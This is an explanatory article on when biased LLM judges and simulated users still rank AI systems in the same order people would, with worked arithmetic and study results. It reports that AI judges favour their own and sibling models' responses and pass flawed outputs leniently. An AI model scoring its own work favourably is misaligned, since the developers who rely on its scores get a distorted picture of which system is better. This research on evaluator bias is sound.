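# When biased simulated-human evaluators rank AI systems correctly

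## Simulated evaluators, rankings and how agreement is measured

People who build or buy AI models often have to decide which of several *systems* (the AI models or agents under comparison) is better. They may need to know whether a new version improves on the last, which of two training methods to keep, or which product to offer customers. To judge how well a system serves its users, developers and alignment researchers increasingly use a language model instead of asking those users. This *simulated-human evaluator* may grade the systems' answers, play the customer or student who talks to them, or do both.

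Simulated evaluators have biases. Some reward length for its own sake, and some tolerate a clumsy agent more than a person would. A biased evaluator may still rank systems in the same order as people would, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high for everyone still shows which of two people is heavier. That order is enough for anyone who only has to choose between the systems. But a language model's bias may differ from one system to another, which can change the order.

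### Why models stand in for people

The first reason to use simulated evaluators is that they save money and time. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a model's verdict costs orders of magnitude less than a human annotator's. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 customer-service tasks, all with the same agent. A developer who changed the agent would have to recruit people again to test the new version.

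Simulated evaluation is also easier to repeat, because a developer can keep the evaluating model and its instructions fixed while the agent changes, whereas a second group of people always differs somewhat from the first. But a fixed model can still give different verdicts on the same comparison. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ran 500 comparisons three times on each of five models, and all three verdicts matched in 81% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

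Some abilities can be graded without a simulated human, because a mathematics problem has an answer key and a test suite can check a program. There is no answer key for whether a reply helped the person who asked for it. Zheng and colleagues started from this gap, since multiple-choice benchmarks could not effectively distinguish the chat models that users strongly preferred from the raw models they were built on. A mistake by a simulated-human evaluator is therefore a mistake about what people want, and it can spread to later systems. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes training set-ups that place a simulated user inside the reinforcement-learning loop, where its quirks help shape the next system as well as grade the current one.

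### Judges and simulated users

An *LLM judge* reads finished outputs. In the most common format, it sees a request and two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. In another, it scores a single response. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) asked the same models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", for a yes or no on whether the response was good (with the probability of "yes" as the score), and for a comparison with a fixed anchor response. The choice of format affected the rankings nearly as much as the choice of judge model.

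The name "LLM-as-a-judge" and the first systematic study of the practice come from Zheng and colleagues' 2023 paper. Its particulars are now history (the best judge was GPT-4), but the field still uses its vocabulary. They wrote MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 raters, most of them graduate students, and reported that GPT-4 matched human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. They also drew up what became the standard list of judge biases:

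- **Position.** The judge favours whichever answer comes first, or second. When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent result 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%.
- **Length.** They padded 23 answers by restating a list in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, GPT-4 in 9%.
- **Self-preference.** GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 25% higher, though the researchers thought their data too thin to establish a general tendency.

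Some of these biases have persisted more than others. Among the fifteen judges in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, length bias was strong in cheap models and absent in frontier ones. Self-preference is still common. Han and Kim cite an analysis of twelve judges on 2026 data in which most favoured their own responses and those of sibling models. Zheng and colleagues already had a workable remedy for position bias, which is to ask the judge twice with the order swapped and count a contradiction as a tie.

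A *simulated user* writes the human side of a conversation with the system being evaluated. The idea predates current language models; *MirrorBench* (2026) traces it to rule-based programs that followed an agenda to train and test dialogue systems. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of customer-service agents, a language model receives a description of a customer's goal, such as changing a flight or returning an order, and talks to an agent that must follow company policy and use software tools. A program then compares the final state of the database with the expected one. The simulated user does not judge the agent in τ-bench, though in other set-ups it fills in a satisfaction survey after the conversation.

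A simulated user can still distort the result, because its behaviour changes what the agent does. It decides when to reveal information, and in some newer benchmarks it also acts on the environment it shares with the agent. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users tended to give complete information at the start and, when the agent made a mistake, to redirect it without complaint where people would object. An agent that is poor at asking questions may then never have to ask one. Even a fair judge who reads the transcript later sees a conversation that went more smoothly than it would have with a person.

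### Verdict, level and order

An evaluator can be right or wrong in its individual verdicts, the level of its scores, or its ordering of the systems. The invented example below shows the difference. People and an evaluator each mark the same 100 attempts by each of three systems as a pass or a fail.

| System | Passes, people | Passes, evaluator | Attempts with the same verdict | Rank, people | Rank, evaluator |
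|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 85 | 65 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 78 | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 60 | 3 | 3 |

This evaluator ranks the three systems in the correct order, even though it gets more than a third of its verdicts wrong and overstates every success rate by 15 to 20 percentage points. Those errors make it unsuitable for deciding whether system C is good enough to release or for identifying individual failures to repair.

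An evaluator can also agree with people on nearly every verdict and still rank the systems wrongly. As Gera and colleagues stress, a ranking depends on how errors are distributed across systems, which a count of errors doesn't show. For example, an evaluator might match people on every attempt by A and C, and err only by passing 11 of B's failed attempts. It would be right on 289 of 300 verdicts (96%), but its errors would raise B's score to 71 and wrongly put B ahead of A.

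Much of the criticism of simulated users concerns the level of the scores they produce. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user, and Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users inflated success rates above the human baseline. These findings are good reasons to distrust a reported success rate, but they do not by themselves show that the ranking of agents is wrong, since a nine-point shift that affected every agent equally would leave the ranking unchanged.

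### From verdicts to a ranking

If a judge scores each response separately, the simplest way to rank systems is by their mean or median score. If the judge compares responses in pairs, one can compute each system's win rate against every other system and average those rates, as Zheng and colleagues did. This works when all the systems meet each other about equally often. Otherwise, a system that faced weak opponents looks stronger than it is.

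The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by giving each system a single strength, p. The probability that system i beats system j is then

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

so a system of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times in four. A fitting procedure searches for the set of strengths that makes the observed wins and losses most probable. Because a win over a strong opponent raises the estimate more than a win over a weak one, the schedule matters much less, and the model can rank two systems that never met. Han and Kim had votes on 33 of the 36 possible pairs among nine systems, and the model ordered all 36. They counted a tie as half a win for each side. The price is an assumption that one number per system is enough; if people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths could reproduce it.

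### Human-preference leaderboards

Checking whether an evaluator ranks systems correctly requires a *reference ranking*, usually from human votes or ratings. The best-known source is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a *human-preference leaderboard* that opened in 2023. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month and now has more than 82 million.

In Arena's battle mode, a user types any request, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for one, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. The models' names appear only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* says that votes in the site's other modes, where users choose the models by name, do not affect the ranking. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to enter the ranking, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Arena shows new and leading models more often than others and reweights the data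 to compensate. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes to compute scores with confidence intervals. The company published the code under its earlier name, LMArena, including a variant that adjusts for the style of the responses.

In Arena's weekly ranking for October 5–11, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon was first with 1525 points (±9) and Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 1507 (±8), according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). On an Elo-type scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, an 18-point lead means that voters should prefer the leader about 53% of the time. The models from second to sixth place were within six points of each other, too close for the votes to separate them with any confidence. Pairs like these, called *near-equal pairs*, are common at the top of a leaderboard.

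Even at Arena's scale, human votes take time to arrive, and Arena has begun to simulate them. According to Arena, its AutoEval service trains a scoring model on past human votes, uses that model to vote on a new system's responses, and applies the usual ranking procedure to the results.

### Kappa, rho and tau

For single verdicts the usual measure is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects raw agreement for luck:

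κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. System A in the table shows why correcting for chance matters. People and the evaluator agree on 65 of its 100 attempts. People pass 70% and the evaluator passes 85%, so two raters passing attempts at random at those rates would agree on 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 64%. Kappa is 0.01/0.36, or about 0.03, which means the evaluator's verdicts are almost useless for telling which of A's attempts succeeded.

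Rank correlations measure the order. *Kendall's tau* looks at every pair of systems and takes the share that both rankings order the same way minus the share that they order oppositely. A pair in opposite orders is a *rank reversal*. Without ties, n systems form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so nine systems form 36:

- 2 reversals: (34 − 2)/36 = 0.89
- 6 reversals: (30 − 6)/36 = 0.67
- 15 reversals: (21 − 15)/36 = 0.17

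Han and Kim obtained these values from their five judges. The lowest value indicates almost no agreement, since tau would be zero if 18 pairs, half of the total, were reversed. For any tau, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2. A tau of 0.8 therefore means that one pair in ten is reversed, which would be about 195 pairs among the 63 systems in Gera and colleagues' study.

*Spearman's rho* is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the number of places by which a system's two ranks differ. Because d is squared, one large misplacement lowers rho more than tau. If an evaluator drops the best of nine systems to last place and keeps the other eight in order, the 8 reversals give a tau of 0.56 but a rho of 0.40. Han and Kim report a tau of 0.89 and a rho of 0.97 for both of their judges, which had only swapped two pairs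 of adjacent systems.

One of the two had a kappa of only 0.27, so low agreement on verdicts does occur alongside high agreement on order in real data. However, neither rank correlation weighs reversals by their importance. Swapping first and second place lowers tau exactly as much as swapping eighth and ninth, but most users of a ranking only want the few best items, as *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* points out.

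### Three views of biased evaluators

An evaluator's error consists of a *uniform bias*, which is the same for every system, and a *system-specific bias*, which differs from system to system (statisticians call it an interaction). The evaluator in the table added 15, 18 and 20 passes, so its uniform bias was about 18 and its system-specific biases were only a few points. These were too small to change the ranking, because the *true gap* between neighbouring systems, meaning the difference on the human measure, was 10.

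Researchers disagree about how closely real evaluators resemble that one. One view is that bias largely cancels when systems are compared, because the evaluator treats them all alike. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that this condition is enough to recover the ranking when scores have only two levels. Another view is that bias depends on the system and can reverse the order. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), three different models came first across five judges. A third view is that rankings hold when systems differ widely in quality and fail when they are nearly equal. Zheng and colleagues had already seen this pattern in 2023, when GPT-4 agreed with people more often the further apart two models were.

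## The view that bias cancels when systems are compared

Comparing two systems means subtracting one score from the other, and the subtraction removes any error that both scores contain. The case for trusting a biased evaluator's ranking rests on this. Write the average score that an evaluator gives to system s as

Y_s = Q_s + u + b_s + e_s

where Q_s is the system's quality on the reference measure, u is the uniform bias, b_s is the system-specific bias and e_s is noise, such as the luck of which prompts came up. For systems A and B, u appears in both scores and drops out:

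Y_A − Y_B = (Q_A − Q_B) + (b_A − b_B) + (e_A − e_B)

With enough samples the noise averages out, which leaves

observed gap = true gap + difference between the two system-specific biases

Uniform bias of any size therefore leaves the order unchanged. System-specific bias does too, as long as it favours the worse system by less than the true gap. In the earlier table, it shrank the gap between A and B from 10 points to 7, and A stayed ahead.

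Statistical models of judges lead to the same result. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) splits 350,000 scores from LLM judges into parts due to the system, the prompt, the judge and their combinations. Educational testing has long used this method for human examiners. The formula for the error of a comparison includes the system-by-judge part, which corresponds to b_s, but not the judge's overall severity.

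For verdicts on pairs of responses, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, extend the Bradley-Terry model. In their version the log-odds that A beats B are

θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_A − λ_B

where θ is a system's ability, γ is the advantage of the slot in which A's response appears, and λ is the judge's affinity for each system. This is the gap identity again, with a term for position. Severity is missing because a judge that only picks a winner sets no level. Katoch and colleagues need a severity term only for judges that score responses one at a time.

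### What each assumption removes

A uniform bias cancels only if it shifts both scores by the same amount, so both systems must face the same prompts, instructions and evaluator. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 178 requests that scientists had put to an AI agent, compares two models only on the same task under the same judge. This pairing keeps differences in task difficulty and judge severity from affecting the comparison.

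When different judges score two systems, the gap between the systems' scores includes the whole difference in the judges' severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart, and switching between versions of the same model shifted the marks by up to 133 points. A developer who scored last year's agent with the old version of a judge and this year's with the new one could mistake such a shift for progress.

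If different judges must score the systems, one can estimate each judge's leniency and subtract it. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with five calibrated judges, does this with one fixed offset per judge. A lab can then use any of the five judges to place a model within three ranks of its position on the shared scale.

Averaging over many prompts removes noise, but it does not touch system-specific bias, because the judge repeats that error on every new prompt. Anand worked out how far extra prompts can help. With a single judge, the reliability of the scores can never exceed

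σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

where σ_s² is the variance between systems and σ_sj² is the variance of the system-by-judge part. A value of 1 would mean that judges never differ in how they treat particular systems. For six current judges that scored responses from 0 to 5, the limit was 0.80 on prompts from MT-bench and 0.92 on prompts from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. When judges instead picked the better of two responses, and saw each pair in both orders, the limit rose to 0.99.

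That last figure is some of the best evidence for the cancellation view, although it comes from only eleven systems and four judges. Another limitation is that Anand measured how far the judges differ from one another, so a preference they all share, perhaps for confident prose, would count as quality.

Showing each pair of responses in both orders removes the effect of position, even if some systems gain more than others from coming first, because every system comes first equally often. In Anand's data, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often on average when its response came first. Putting every system first against a common opponent would have cancelled this advantage only if it were the same for all of them, but it varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25.

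Position bias can also favour some systems over others when they don't appear equally often in each position. In the MT-bench data that Katoch and colleagues analysed, the judges tended to favour the second response. Claude-v1's responses appeared second far more often than first, and the reverse was true for LLaMA-13B.

Even when a judge scores one response at a time, the order of the criteria in its instructions affects the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared a fixed order with a balanced one, and the top-scoring response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Rankings of single responses to one prompt, like these, are noisier than rankings of systems over hundreds of prompts.

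The assumption that b_A and b_B are equal, or nearly equal, is harder to satisfy. Hiding the systems' names removes bias that depends on the names, but if the judge scores longer responses or a certain style higher, it will still favour whichever system writes that way.

### A pass/fail judge with equal error rates

Many evaluators return only a pass or a fail, and for them there is a version of the argument that does not need the error to be the same size for every system. Suppose the judge passes a share t of good outputs and a share f of bad ones, whichever system produced them. If a system truly succeeds at a rate θ, its observed pass rate is

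tθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (t − f)θ

This is the standard formula for an imperfect test, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to LLM judges. Take a lenient judge that passes 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, and two systems that truly succeed 70% and 60% of the time:

- A: 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 72%
- B: 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 66%

The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but A is still ahead. In general, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by t − f, known as Youden's J, which is 0.6 here. The order holds whenever J is positive, meaning the judge passes good outputs more often than bad ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition as a requirement that the judge do better than random guessing. At J = 0 every system would get the same score, and a negative J would reverse the ranking.

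In this example, the judge added 2 points to A's score and 6 to B's, because B, the weaker system, had more bad outputs to be lenient about. The error is therefore not uniform in the sense of the gap identity. The ranking is still correct because the judge treats outputs of the same quality alike, and this kind of distortion can shrink the true gap only by a fixed fraction (here 40%) and cannot eliminate it.

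Ranking the systems does not require knowing t or f, only assuming that J is positive and that the error rates are the same for every system. Recovering the true success rates would require both numbers, and therefore a sample of outputs that people had marked. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the second assumption and reports a real comparison in which error rates differed between two models and a correction that assumed equal rates ranked them in the wrong order.

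The smaller gap does take more data to detect. People would have to mark about 175 outputs from each system for a 10-point gap between 70% and 60% to reach the usual 95% significance threshold. The judge, which gives the systems 72% and 66%, would have to mark about 455.

### Ratings with more than two levels

The argument does not extend to average ratings, because a judge that never rates a worse output above a better one can still put two systems' averages in the wrong order. Suppose people rate two outputs from system A 10 and 2, and two outputs from system B 5 and 5. The judge gives the same ratings as people, except that it never goes above 6. People's ratings average 6 for A and 5 for B, while the judge's average 4 for A and 5 for B.

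| | Ratings by people | Mean | Ratings by judge | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2 | 6 | 6, 2 | 4 |
| B | 5, 5 | 5 | 5, 5 | 5 |

The judge ranks B above A even though it has not put any pair of outputs in the wrong order. A's lead came entirely from one excellent output, and the cap removed most of the credit for it. The same reversal can happen without a hard cap. If the judge gave the best output 6.5, still above any 6, A's mean would be 4.25 and B would still win. LLM judges bunch their ratings in practice, and all three judges in *K-Bench* put a large share of their scores at 8 and 9 out of 10. Katoch and colleagues warn more generally against averaging such scores as if the steps between them were equal, a mistake that more data cannot fix.

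A stronger condition, *stochastic dominance*, rules this reversal out. System A's ratings stochastically dominate B's if the share of A's outputs that reach a given cut-off on the rating scale is at least as large as B's at every cut-off, and larger at some. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) gives the formal definition, along with the property that any increasing function of the ratings then has a higher average for the dominating system. A judge that stretches or compresses parts of the scale without changing the order of outputs applies such a function, so it still gives A the higher average.

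In the example, A fails the test because all of B's outputs reach 5 and only half of A's do. If A's ratings had been 10 and 5, A would have dominated B, and the capped means would have been 5.5 and 5. Economists who study survey answers about happiness face the same problem, because nobody knows whether the step from 7 to 8 equals the step from 3 to 4. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) gives a matching criterion for such surveys. If no order-preserving rescaling can reverse an estimated effect, the effect has the same sign at every cut-off.

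Pass/fail marks have a single cut-off, so the system with the higher success rate always dominates, and the pass/fail case needs no extra condition. With longer scales, a developer can check for dominance on a sample that people have rated. Dominance is most likely to fail when one system's results vary between excellent and poor while the other's are consistent.

Asking the judge to compare outputs in pairs also avoids the problem with the scale, but the resulting win rate measures how often one system is better, not by how much. In the example, A's 10 beats both of B's outputs and A's 2 loses to both, with or without the cap, so the two systems tie.

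### Judges that differ in severity but agree on order

If bias mostly cancels, judges with very different standards should produce similar rankings. This largely happened in *K-Bench*, where three judges marked 1,602 attempts by nine models. The strictest judge considered 22.2% of the attempts fully successful and the most lenient 48.9%, yet the three judges' rankings differed only in the top two places.

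*Pander Score* (2026), a benchmark of sycophancy (deferring to a user's beliefs), had a similar result. Changing the judge reordered only models that were statistically tied.

*CyclicJudge* provides evidence both for and against this view. On MT-bench, the winner changed with the judge. On MindEval, where each system conducts ten-turn therapy sessions with a simulated patient, four of the five judges ranked the five systems identically, even though their scores were far apart. Llama 3.3 70B received 4.29 out of 5 from one judge and 2.85 from another, and both placed it fourth. The difference between those two judges also varied by system. One put Claude Sonnet 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.2 by 0.16 points, and the other, which was Claude itself, by 1.45. The order held because the system-specific part of their disagreement happened not to reverse any of the gaps between systems.

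Correlation with human marks can hide even large differences in severity between judges. In Sunkavalli's study, the twelve judges were up to 219 points apart, but their correlations with the human marks all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. The judges were marking pupils' essays, so the finding supports the arithmetic of cancellation more than any claim about AI systems.

Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because it can't reveal a bias that all the judges share. Shared bias is a real possibility, since Han and Kim found that when one judge disagreed with the human vote on a comparison, the others tended to disagree with it too.

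An older study, *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), did check against people. It gave nine models 400 trivia questions and had thirteen automatic judges mark the answers as correct or incorrect. One crude judge, "contains", was a text search that passed a response if a reference answer appeared anywhere in it. Another was Mistral 7B, a small language model. These two had mediocre agreement with people on single answers, scoring 0.64 and 0.66 on Scott's pi (a relative of Cohen's kappa), while human markers reached 0.96. Yet their rankings of the models had Spearman correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 with the human ranking, similar to that of GPT-4 Turbo, whose agreement on single answers was 0.87.

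Those correlations are averages over five random draws of six models from the nine. The scores for all nine, in percent, allow a closer look:

| Model | People | "Contains" | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.50 | 70.00 | 96.25 |
| Llama-2 70B base | 83.75 | 68.00 | 90.50 |
| Llama-2 13B base | 72.75 | 60.00 | 80.75 |
| Llama-2 70B chat | 72.25 | 59.50 | 82.50 |
| Mistral 7B base | 71.75 | 57.25 | 80.25 |
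| Llama-2 7B base | 62.50 | 50.75 | 72.50 |
| Mistral 7B instruct | 60.75 | 44.00 | 72.00 |
| Llama-2 13B chat | 56.50 | 46.25 | 74.75 |
| Llama-2 7B chat | 56.00 | 39.00 | 69.00 |

"Contains" scored the models about 15 points too low on average, and Mistral 7B scored them about 10 points too high, but most of that error cancels when the models are compared. Over all nine models, the rank correlation is 0.98 for "contains", which reverses one of the 36 pairs, and 0.93 for Mistral 7B, which reverses three. Mistral 7B shrinks the gap between the best and worst models from 35.5 points to 27.25, roughly as the pass/fail formula predicts for a lenient judge.

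The gap identity explains the one pair that "contains" got wrong. People put Mistral 7B instruct 4.25 points ahead of Llama-2 13B chat. The text search scored Mistral 16.75 points lower than people did, but Llama only 10.25 points lower. That 6.5-point difference was larger than the true gap, so the observed gap was −2.25.

These results show that a judge can rank models well even when it marks answers poorly, but they come from favourable conditions. Trivia questions have reference answers, people hardly disagreed about the marks, and the nine models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 91.5%. Developers today more often compare models that are much closer in quality, on requests with no reference answer.

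### Conditions for replacing people with personas

Some researchers want to go further and replace field experiments. In a field experiment a company shows competing adverts or prices to real customers and measures the response. The substitute is a panel of *personas*, which are language models that each answer in character from a description of a person, such as age, occupation and past survey answers. Kang (2025), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, asked when such a panel can take the place of people in a benchmark that compares methods, for example two algorithms that write adverts. Kang sets two conditions:

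- *Aggregate-only observation.* The method receives one overall score for each submission and never sees individual votes or who cast them.
- *Method-blind evaluation.* The score depends only on the submission. It does not depend on which method produced it.

Kang proves that the method cannot distinguish the swap from an ordinary change of audience, such as moving a test from New York to Jakarta, if and only if both conditions hold.

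A small counterexample shows why individual votes must stay hidden. Each panel has two voters who answer yes or no, and the benchmark reports only whether they disagreed. Each voter says yes to a certain submission 10% of the time in one panel and 90% of the time in the other. The voters disagree 18% of the time in both panels, so the reported scores look the same. But a method that uses a single vote to choose its next submission will behave differently with the two panels.

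Kang's conditions make a persona panel a well-behaved benchmark, but they don't ensure that the panel ranks systems as people would, which the cancellation view requires. Personas and people may prefer different adverts, just as people in Jakarta may prefer the advert that New Yorkers liked less. Kang does not claim otherwise, and regards matching scores as neither necessary nor expected.

The sample-size rule in the same work has the same limit. Suppose the average ratings of two submissions differ by Δ and individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ. If panel averages are normally distributed, a panel of L personas puts the two in the wrong order with a probability of at most

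exp(−LΔ² / 4σ²)

For a difference of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, about 300 personas bring this down to 5%. Here "wrong" means different from the verdict that an unlimited number of personas would give. The rule accounts only for noise, and adding personas does not reduce a bias that they share.

Method-blind evaluation also rules out less system-specific bias than its name suggests. Kang points out that evaluators can mark a submission down for containing the words "as an AI language model" and still be method-blind, because they are reacting to the submission itself. By the same reasoning, a method-blind judge may favour long answers or a style like its own.

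This happened at the top of the ranking in *K-Bench*. The benchmark removed the names of models and vendors from everything the judges saw, and withheld running costs that might have identified a vendor. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the three judges, still came first, 0.42 points out of 10 ahead of Claude Opus 5. As a judge, it gave Claude Opus 5 a score 1.8 points lower than the other two judges did. Claude Opus 5 came first on either of those two judges' scores alone.

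## The view that bias depends on the system and can reverse the order

The cancellation argument fails when an evaluator is kinder to one system than to another. If A's true lead over B is Δ, the gap identity puts the observed gap at Δ + b_A − b_B once the noise has averaged out. That is negative when

b_B − b_A > Δ

The better system ranks lower whenever the evaluator's bias favors the other system by more than the true gap between them. For example, an evaluator that scores A correctly but overrates B by 3 points will rank B above A if A's true lead is less than 3 points.

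More data from the same evaluator then only narrows the confidence interval around a gap with the wrong sign.

### A system that fails persuasively

The pass/fail judge of the earlier example kept its systems in order because it passed the same share of bad outputs from each. Now suppose that B's failures are more persuasive than A's. The true success rates are still 70% and 60%, and the judge still passes 90% of good outputs from either system, but it passes 30% of A's bad outputs and 50% of B's:

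- A: 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 72%
- B: 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 74%

The judge added 2 points to A's score and 14 to B's. That 12-point difference is larger than the true gap of 10, so the judge ranks B above A. The order flips once the judge passes more than 45% of B's bad outputs.

This judge shows no obvious problem from outside. It passes good outputs more often than bad ones for both systems, and its verdicts match people's on 79% of outputs, close to the figure Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4. With 100 outputs from each system, A would still come out ahead by luck in roughly 35% of evaluations. That share falls to about 15% with 1,000 outputs from each, and with 10,000 A would almost never come out ahead.

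Real judges can be much more lenient towards bad outputs than this one. For AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, researchers at the National University of Singapore had 14 models assess feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty student programs. The judges recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A judge that passes 96% of both systems' good outputs and 75% of their bad ones shrinks the 10-point gap so much that B would overtake A if the judge passed 81% of B's bad outputs instead. The more bad outputs a judge passes, the less extra leniency towards B it takes to reverse the order.

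A simulated user can favour one of two agents, for instance by volunteering a detail that only that agent would have failed to ask for.

### Separating strictness from favour

The scores in *CyclicJudge* make it possible to separate a judge's strictness from its favour towards particular systems (the judge-by-system part), because five models each marked all five, themselves included. These are the average marks out of 10 on MT-bench, with a column for each judge:

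| System | Qwen | Llama | GPT | Gemini | Claude | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |

GPT is a strict judge. Its marks average 7.55, against 8.22 for the whole table, so it marks 0.66 lower than the panel. If it were only strict, it would have given Gemini 8.09 and itself 8.06. Instead it gave Gemini 8.20 and itself 8.67. Strictness lowered both scores equally, so it could not change their order. GPT's extra 0.61 for its own answers put it ahead of Gemini, which led by only 0.03 in the average. Llama put Claude first, and Gemini and Claude both put Gemini first.

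Applied to every cell of the table, the same calculation attributes about 60% of the variance between judges to strictness and about 40% to the judge-by-system part. *CyclicJudge* estimates the judges' offsets separately for each system, so its figure for judge variance combines both parts and overstates the threat to the ranking.

All five judges scored themselves higher than their strictness and the panel's opinion would predict. Qwen had the largest excess, at 1.15 points. It tied for first place by its own marks but came last in the panel's average. Qwen, by far the smallest of the five models, hardly distinguished between the systems. Its marks for them were within 0.15 points of one another, which is about the margin of error on each. Giving every system nearly the same mark overrates the weakest one most, and the panel ranked Qwen weakest, so its large excess need not indicate extreme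 self-preference.

On MindEval, the benchmark of simulated therapy sessions, Qwen was the only judge to depart from the common order, placing GPT first and Claude third. The judge-by-system share of the variance was no smaller there, at about 46%. *CyclicJudge* suggests that rubrics written for a particular field may reduce stylistic self-preference. Claude's average lead of 0.50 on a five-point scale also helps explain the agreement. But GPT led Gemini by only 0.08, and all five judges, including Gemini, still put GPT ahead. Even large biases can leave the order of two close systems unchanged if both benefit about equally.

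*CyclicJudge* proposes that judges take turns, so that each marks an equal share of every system's responses. This requires no more judge calls than using a single judge. With five judge calls per MT-bench question, a single judge picked a different winner than the full panel did in 51% of resampled evaluations, compared with 20% when judges took turns. The target was the panel's own average, so these figures measure how well each method reproduces the panel's result with fewer judge calls.

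### Length and format

Suppose a judge adds 0.1 points for every 100 words, and B's answers run 300 words longer than A's. B then gains 0.3 points over A, ten times the gap between the top two systems in the table. This is not an error if people also value the extra words. The judge's comparisons alone cannot show whether people do, because each comparison reflects the systems' style and quality together.

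Rewriting experiments get around this by changing how an answer is presented and checking whether the verdict changes. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports on a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University in which GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases after the researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, and in 36.6% after they changed the length. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the frontier judges in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* had no length bias, so the problem has shrunk for developers who can afford such judges.

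Length bias has not disappeared, and it varies between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found length bias in all but one, Skywork. The choice of judge could therefore change which of two similarly good systems ranks higher when one is terse and the other wordy. The same paper warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such biases.

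### Judges that favour their own answers

Self-preference is a problem for rankings because the models that developers trust as judges are often among the systems they want to rank. In the September 2026 analysis of twelve judges that Han and Kim cite, Arena (2026) found that LLM judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. If voters chose a model's response in 40% of its battles, a judge with that average bias would choose its own in 68%. The difference is about 200 points on an Elo-type scale, and in October only 18 points separated first place from second.

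*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found the same tendency in medicine. Eight models answered medical questions, and each then ranked all eight answers. Every judge favoured itself, ranking its own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). Neither knowing which model had written an answer nor the order of presentation explained this.

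A shift of that size would not have changed the winner, Claude Opus 5, which had an average rank of 1.89 and came first in 69.3% of judgments. But the two Qwen models had average ranks of 6.52 and 6.99, so an average amount of self-preference could easily have reversed their order if one of them had been the only judge. The comparison is only with other models. It shows that judges differ from those models in a consistent direction when ranking their own answers, but not how doctors or patients would have ranked those answers.

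Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people as the reference. They took nine models' responses to 596 prompts, 5,364 in all, and had three trained annotators rate each on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. The nine models rated the same responses. A regression then explained a judge's rating by five things:

rating = judge's strictness + β × human rating + γ (if the response is its own) + λ (if a model of the same family wrote it) + an adjustment for the quality being rated

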